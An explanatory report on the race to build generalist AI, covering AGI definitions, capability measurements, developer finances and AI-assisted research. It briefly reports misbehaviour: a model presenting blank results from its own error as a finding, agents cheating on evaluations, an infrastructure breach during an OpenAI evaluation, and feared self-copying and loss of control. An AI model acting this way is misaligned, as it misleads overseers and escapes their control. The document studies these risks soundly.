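# The race to build generalist AI systems and what it means for risk

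## What is a generalist AI system, and why does a race to build one cause worry?

A generalist AI system can do many kinds of cognitive work, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program and planning an experiment. A narrow system, such as a chess engine, does only one thing. Several large companies are trying to build generalist systems that equal or surpass people, and governments have begun to treat the outcome as a question of national power.

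In May 2024, a group of 25 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that companies were "engaged in a race to create generalist AI systems". In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they asked readers to take seriously the possibility that systems "outperforming human abilities across many critical domains" will arrive before 2040. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Their co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

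They attached no probability to that date, but they did give growth rates. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates make the largest training runs grow roughly tenfold each year. The big technology companies also had the cash to scale up their latest runs by another 100 to 1,000 times. If spending keeps tripling, they would reach that limit in about four to six years, so money alone doesn't justify expecting this growth to continue until 2040. The rest of the argument depends on better chips and methods, and on AI helping to improve AI, which the authors already saw happening in programming and chip design.

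### Breadth, level and autonomy

Phrases such as "human-level AI" mix up three properties. Breadth is the number of different kinds of work a system can do. Level is how well it does them, compared with some group of people. Autonomy is how far it acts towards goals without supervision. A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats the world's top scientists at that task but does nothing else. ChatGPT in 2023 would attempt almost any task, but usually did little better than an unskilled person. A driverless car works without a human driver, but it can only drive.

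*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, introduced the "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates AI systems by the breadth of their abilities and their level of performance. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's writing is compared only with that of literate people. At the "Competent" level, a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging", the lowest AI level, although they already wrote short essays at the Competent level.

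Their treatment of breadth is cruder. They classify a system as either narrow or general, and don't specify which tasks a general system must master or how many. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose finer gradations in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which contrasts the two approaches, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters.

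The two groups mostly agree on autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they distinguish it from generality. Morris and colleagues give it a separate scale of six levels, running from no AI, through AI as a tool or consultant, to a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but a company can still let a very capable system act only when somebody asks. Autonomy is therefore partly a business decision, which competition can influence.

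Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across roughly the full range of cognitive abilities. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology, and definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI at all, uses the full term only for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain.

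| Term and source | Breadth | Level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI, Bengio and colleagues | Most cognitive work | Matches or exceeds people | A separate property that companies are adding |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms people | Required |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Separate scale |
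| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Not part of the definition |
| Full AGI, Aguirre | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Top human experts | Required |
| Superintelligence, Morris and colleagues | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Better than every person | Separate scale |

Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare AI with. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, objects that people differ so much at any given kind of work that there is no "human level", and that an AI will be far above people in some abilities while it is below them in others. Even a system that met the modest-sounding "Competent AGI" standard would have a wider range of skills than any individual, because nobody matches the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. *AI Must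 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that a definition centred on people is general at all, because human abilities cover a small part of what minds could do. That may be right about the word "general", but it matters less for the warning, which concerns the domains people depend on.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated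 adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, an approach the researcher François Chollet favours. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions by himself, so his result is better read as a worked example than as a finding about the field.

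### Measuring generality

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most concrete attempt to measure how general an AI system is. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The ten domains they take from it are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

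OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this measure, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 points out of 10 for reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models on their project page in August 2026, a month before the claims above about GPT-6 Astra.

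A total score across domains can hide a severe weakness in one of them. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 0.81, which sounds close to human level. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Which mean is more suitable depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in most jobs, even if they were excellent at algebra. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain alongside the total.

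Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this objection into a formula. He takes the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0, taken as a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still. Fourati then averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (his total differs by a point) to 24%.

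The true geometric mean of GPT-5's profile is zero, because its memory score is zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor to keep the formula working. With one zero among ten domains, a floor ten times smaller would cut that 16% by about a fifth, even though GPT-5 had not changed. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. In the example above, raising the weak domain from 0 to 0.1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 0.72, while the ordinary mean rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. Ordinary averages therefore make an uneven system look better than it is, stricter formulas exaggerate the importance of its worst score, and the full profile is more informative than either.

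The opposite complaint is that the test is too strict. Hendrycks and colleagues discount workarounds, such as feeding a model a very long text in place of a lasting memory, because they regard them as inefficient and brittle. *A bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that inefficiency is a poor reason to rule out an ability. Under that rule, it argues, people might live for a century alongside machines that are obviously AGIs but still fail the test.

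Google DeepMind's newer framework partly addresses both complaints. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also use ten faculties, but their list includes attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, and social cognition, and it leaves out speed as a separate faculty. The bigger change is that a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the machine, under the same conditions. The result would be a percentile for each faculty, with no single total. The tasks should be private, so that no model can have trained on the answers, and an outside party should check them. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system together with its built-in tools, provided the human volunteers get the same tools. As of March 2026, the framework had no results. The profiles in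 the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

For judging danger, though, a system's strongest abilities may matter more than its gaps. A system needs most of the ten abilities to replace an office worker, but it may need only a few to break into a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point when they list types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, or carry out AI research without people. The phrase "many critical domains" in the *Science* paper sets a lower bar than full AGI for the same reason, so showing that today's systems are not AGI does not address the paper's concern.

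### The warning in four links

Bengio and colleagues never lay out their case about competition step by step. Their passages on it amount to a chain of four claims:

1. Being first is valuable.
2. That makes developers hurry.
3. Hurry reduces care.
4. Less care raises the chance of serious harm.

A reader can doubt any one of these four claims and accept the others. The argument needs all four, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The argument covers only the danger that racing adds, so AI could still be dangerous if one of the claims were false. Bengio and colleagues expect that even well-meaning developers may build systems with unintended goals, and they blame corner-cutting on overconfidence as well as on competition.

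A race is a competition in which building a system first, or being ahead, is worth more than building the same system later. The reward for succeeding at all is large. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a good part of the world's $100 trillion of annual economic output by automating labour, and states fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. The extra reward for being first may be smaller. If competitors can match a new model within a few months, it is limited to what the leader can earn or lock in during those months.

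AI developers are clearly hurrying, but the tripling of investment does not show that rivalry is the cause. It is consistent with a race, but also with an industry in which each company expects to profit from a better product whatever the others do. Even a monopolist would want its revenue early. Showing that rivalry causes the speed would require comparing developers under more and less competitive pressure, which Bengio and colleagues do not attempt.

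They put most weight on the claim that hurry reduces care. Care means the time, money, staff and computing power that a developer spends on making a system safe, and its willingness to delay for that purpose. As long as nobody knows how to make powerful systems reliably safe, they argue, a developer must risk either building an unsafe one or "falling behind competitors who are willing to take more risks". Care can also shrink after release. Once autonomous systems work faster and more cheaply than people, companies and armies may have to cut back on human checking or lose to those who do. The dilemma arises only if safety work puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage, so it would be weaker if customers punished unreliable products.

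The paper's main evidence on how much care is being taken is an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. This shows that the field as a whole gives safety little attention, but it shows much less about the effects of racing. Publications include the work of thousands of academics who are in no race, companies keep some of their safety work private, and the share might be just as low if there were only one developer. Bengio and colleagues cite no case of a company dropping a safety measure because a rival was gaining on it. They say only that, without better rules, companies, militaries and governments "may seek a competitive edge" by cutting corners.

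Less care in development could lead to more harm because alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, can fail. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons. The reward signal in training captures only part of what the developers want, so a system may learn to earn reward without doing what they intended. Training data also never cover every situation, so a system may behave badly in new ones. A capable autonomous system with the wrong goals could gain people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other servers. Bengio and colleagues fear this could end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. Tests give limited protection because they can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The harm from cutting safety work depends on how much that work was helping, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not know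 whether technical research can solve these problems in time.

Their demands follow from the chain. They want major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That share isn't directly comparable with the 1–3%, which counts papers rather than money, but they clearly want more of the research to go to safety. If every developer set aside the same share, none would fall behind by doing so, but any one of them could gain by quietly setting aside less. The proposals therefore also include rules that bind everyone. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments would prepare to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. Until such laws exist, the proposals call on companies to publish "if-then" commitments, each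 naming a dangerous ability and the safety measures the company will take if its tests find it.

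## How close are today's systems to matching people in the domains that matter?

An "if-then" commitment only works if somebody can tell when a model has gained the dangerous ability that triggers it. This is hard in late 2026 because the best models' abilities are very uneven. They can finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a working week, but they still produce charts and research plans that an employer would reject. Much of the difference depends on whether a computer can check the answer.

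### Mathematics and software engineering

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to judge each attempt. Software can do this by running tests on a program or by checking a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in both programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

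In mathematics, a new proof is stronger evidence than GPT-5's full marks on a test designed for well-educated adults. Once a computer has checked every step, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The proof then shows that AI can prove the theorem, without a human comparison group, because no person had proved it before. But it doesn't show how many similar problems the system failed to solve, or how much guidance people gave it.

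The best-known measure for software is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. This length indicates how difficult the task is rather than how long the agent takes, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

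To calculate it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. The agent then tries each task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

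p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

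A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

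That week is a rough figure. In an analysis of its earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) showed how much reasonable choices can change the result. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed also lowered the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's results. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which extends it further into long tasks.

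Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate was less affected, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

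Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, however, is an uneven measure of growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

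The people in METR's comparison also start each task with little context, like a new hire, so a task that takes them a week might take someone who knows the project much less time. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and in follow-up work it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

### AI research

AI research combines programming with decisions about what to try next. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

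OpenAI also said that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This figure shows how heavily the researchers use agents, but not how good the work was or whether anyone would have bothered to do it by hand.

Success rates on real assignments are more informative. In November, OpenAI said its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

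A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is far short of METR's working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon for the best public models on September 1 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times that in Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's.

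Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so about a factor of four came from comparing different models. His data also leave out Anthropic, which has published less about its own use of AI. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Employees may also delegate harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the models become more capable. These objections could shrink the gap, but they would have to explain a factor of more than 30 to remove it. It is safer to assume that benchmark horizons overstate how much unsupervised research a model can do in a working laboratory.

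In an update, METR said its staff had asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of METR's own work, and had judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the test designs are improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", Newsroom America reports.

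### Cybersecurity and biology

A week-long horizon in software is weak evidence of ability in cybersecurity or biology. METR has found similar growth in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers cybersecurity and biology along with nine other fields, including law, finance and chip design. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark on November 2, the best model scored 12% overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November 26 despite being weak at software engineering. An overall score cannot show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how a professional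 would do on the same tasks, since 12% would be alarming if experts scored 15%.

Evidence about cybersecurity also comes from real incidents. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's published misalignment reports include one about a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19, 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. That report's title refers to using peers' work to gain unauthorised access. Such an incident shows that a break-in is possible outside the limits of a test, but it doesn't provide a success rate or a comparison with human hackers.

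Biology lacks the quick feedback that helps models learn to program. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a piece of software works, but a proposed experiment or molecule has to be tested in a laboratory. Computer-based tests can therefore show that a model matches an expert's knowledge or planning, but not that someone following its plan would succeed in the laboratory.

### Everyday professional work

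Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran one of the most direct comparisons with professionals by giving models its own staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

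The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

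Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once models master them keeps the average down, so a flat score in future could hide progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard. The comparison is demanding and realistic, but it covers only one small research organisation.

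Scores on broader tests vary widely. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%. On GDPx, which also covers finance and law, the best model initially scored 12%. Both figures can be right, because each test's makers choose the tasks, how hard they are and how strictly to grade them. The scores are useful for ranking models and tracking them over time, but they don't measure how much of a banker's job AI can do.

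Grading is especially difficult when the client didn't ask for the most valuable part of the work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents in 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one example, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners must usually have lived in a property for two of the five years before the sale to shield up to $250,000 of profit from tax. The agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify, so a grader who checked only the answer to her question would have given it full marks. But the agent didn't mention that she would lose the tax break around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale were delayed.

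Burnell and colleagues likewise say their own proposed tests cannot replace trials in the setting where people will use a system. All these tests also take place at a computer and do not cover nursing, building or repair work, so a model could pass every one and people would still be needed for a large part of the economy's work.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and most independent results come later. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. Public test results are therefore a lower bound on what the leading companies' systems can do.

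Early access helps outside evaluators only a little. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it on five tasks. METR wrote the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved it.

In October METR got a much closer look at how AI was affecting research inside Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, including that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition is therefore one reason the public has to take such conclusions largely on trust.

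The only estimate of the gap between internal and public models comes from a forum comment. METR's report includes a chart of unnamed internal models beside public ones, and dprkay noticed that two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. With scores rising by 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. This estimate depends on guesses about which models the chart shows, and it compares only models of the same date, so it leaves out any delay before release. If a company used a model for three months before releasing it, the public would be about seven more points behind on the same trend.

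### The record against the forecast

The 2024 forecast by Bengio and colleagues gave a wide range, "the current decade or the next". In software, progress since then has surprised even people who expected it to be fast. In January 2026, the longest time horizon of any model was about 5 hours. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By March, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The November result, about a 40-hour working week, is at the edge of what she thought likely in January, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

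Thirteen years remain before 2040, and models can already do long, well-specified technical tasks that few people could do. The 2024 forecast therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps cautious, for work that a computer can check. For work that depends on judgement, the evidence is a handful of small tests in which models are improving but still fall short. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's November update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so any date for models overtaking people at it is little more than a guess.

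## Who is racing, and does competition make development faster?

How soon AI overtakes people at such work depends partly on how hard developers work to improve it. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris.

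### The developers and their money

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their finances are the easiest to follow. Both quote a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's run rate later stalled, and at the end of November it was $50 billion, about the same as two months before, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

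Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which raises its revenue in this comparison. In September, reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion on that basis. Without the adjustment, it was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The two companies are therefore closer in size than their usual figures suggest.

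According to investment writer Adam Sharp's *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion on data centres and computing up to 2030. That is nearly $190 billion a year over four years, almost four times its current revenue. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at $13.5 billion and says the company has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round.

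Anthropic is in a stronger position. It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), but its revenue has since overtaken its computing costs. In November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) puts the amount it has promised to pay suppliers at $441 billion, and Parekh (2026, *AI*) puts it at about $800 billion, probably because they count different contracts.

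Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) puts Google's current investment at $185 billion. Mistral has far less money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, roughly a fortieth of what Anthropic raised from its share sale.

The American companies' models are close in ability, and the Chinese developers trail the best of them by some months. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) attributes the American lead mainly to better access to compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models.

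### What the leader wins, and for how long

A developer with the best model hopes to attract customers, investors and researchers, all of whom help it build the next one. OpenAI's recent trouble shows how quickly a developer can lose them. Landymore links OpenAI's flat revenue to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, and investors hesitated over the company the same autumn they bought Anthropic's shares. Falling behind can also hurt morale. In July, some Google staff blamed their burnout on feeling one step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

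The largest possible prize is an early start on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 report, which Goldstein quotes, that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". When progress is faster, the same delay leaves a company further behind. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is six months behind. If both double their speed and the delay stays at six months, the gap in ability doubles.

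Leads have been short so far. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, after more than seven months without releasing a model above its cheaper "Flash" class. Two months before the release, Google employees were telling Axios how far the company had slipped. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the new model scored 53 on the firm's index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model in the same class had scored 30.

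Google's Argon matched the leading model, Astra, in ability, but it was cheaper only because of a 50% launch discount. Argon cost $1.99 per test task with the discount and would cost $3.98 at full price, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A follower may therefore have to give up revenue to win back customers, some of whom will already have built their software around the leader's model.

Copying can shorten a lead further. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It alleged that they had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also let companies build on a rival's work without repeating the training. But if a developer keeps its best system for its own researchers, competitors can copy only its older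 ones, so a lead in self-improvement might last longer than a lead in products.

### How rivalry adds speed

Rivalry gives companies a reason to buy computing power before they know they will need it. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a company that orders too little can't quickly correct the mistake. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (You and Bye), which made much larger orders possible. According to Goldstein's figures, total AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022.

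But extra spending doesn't immediately produce an equal amount of extra research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts the company would remain "supply constrained" throughout 2026. When chips are scarce, some of the money companies spend bidding against each other only raises prices or shifts capacity from one company to another. Competition speeds up development more once chip manufacturers have had time to expand production.

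Competition can also bring releases forward. On January 17, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's next model, o3-mini, would arrive in about two weeks. Later that month DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31, in line with the schedule he had given before R1 came out. His promise is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure changed o3-mini's release date.

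In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* recounts that Pichai did this to "significantly accelerate our progress". Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026. These launches may reflect work that Google had been doing for a year, so they are weak evidence of how fast its research was moving.

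Companies also compete for the few people who have trained a frontier model. Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI that summer and became chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. John Schulman, who helped found OpenAI, went to Anthropic and then to the start-up Thinking Machines. People who move bring their experience, so methods spread faster than through published papers. High pay may also draw talented people into AI from other fields. But when a researcher moves between AI companies, the first company's loss offsets at least part of the second's gain.

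Companies also copy each other's methods. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek published its own method with R1 four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time such models appeared. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which was based on tests that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. A new method can therefore speed up progress across the industry, though mostly on the kinds of work it suits.

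### AI that helps build AI

Developers now use each new model to help build the next. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 expert workshop, that some observers expect this to lead to fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found progress on well-defined tasks running at about twice its earlier rate. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors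 had probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the tests, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1 times, there would be very little acceleration to explain.

Even the central estimate is much smaller than the growth in AI's output. Goldstein reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. If eight times the code comes with only twice the progress, something other than writing code must be limiting research, possibly computing power or the time people need to choose experiments and understand the results. Some of the extra code may also be of little use.

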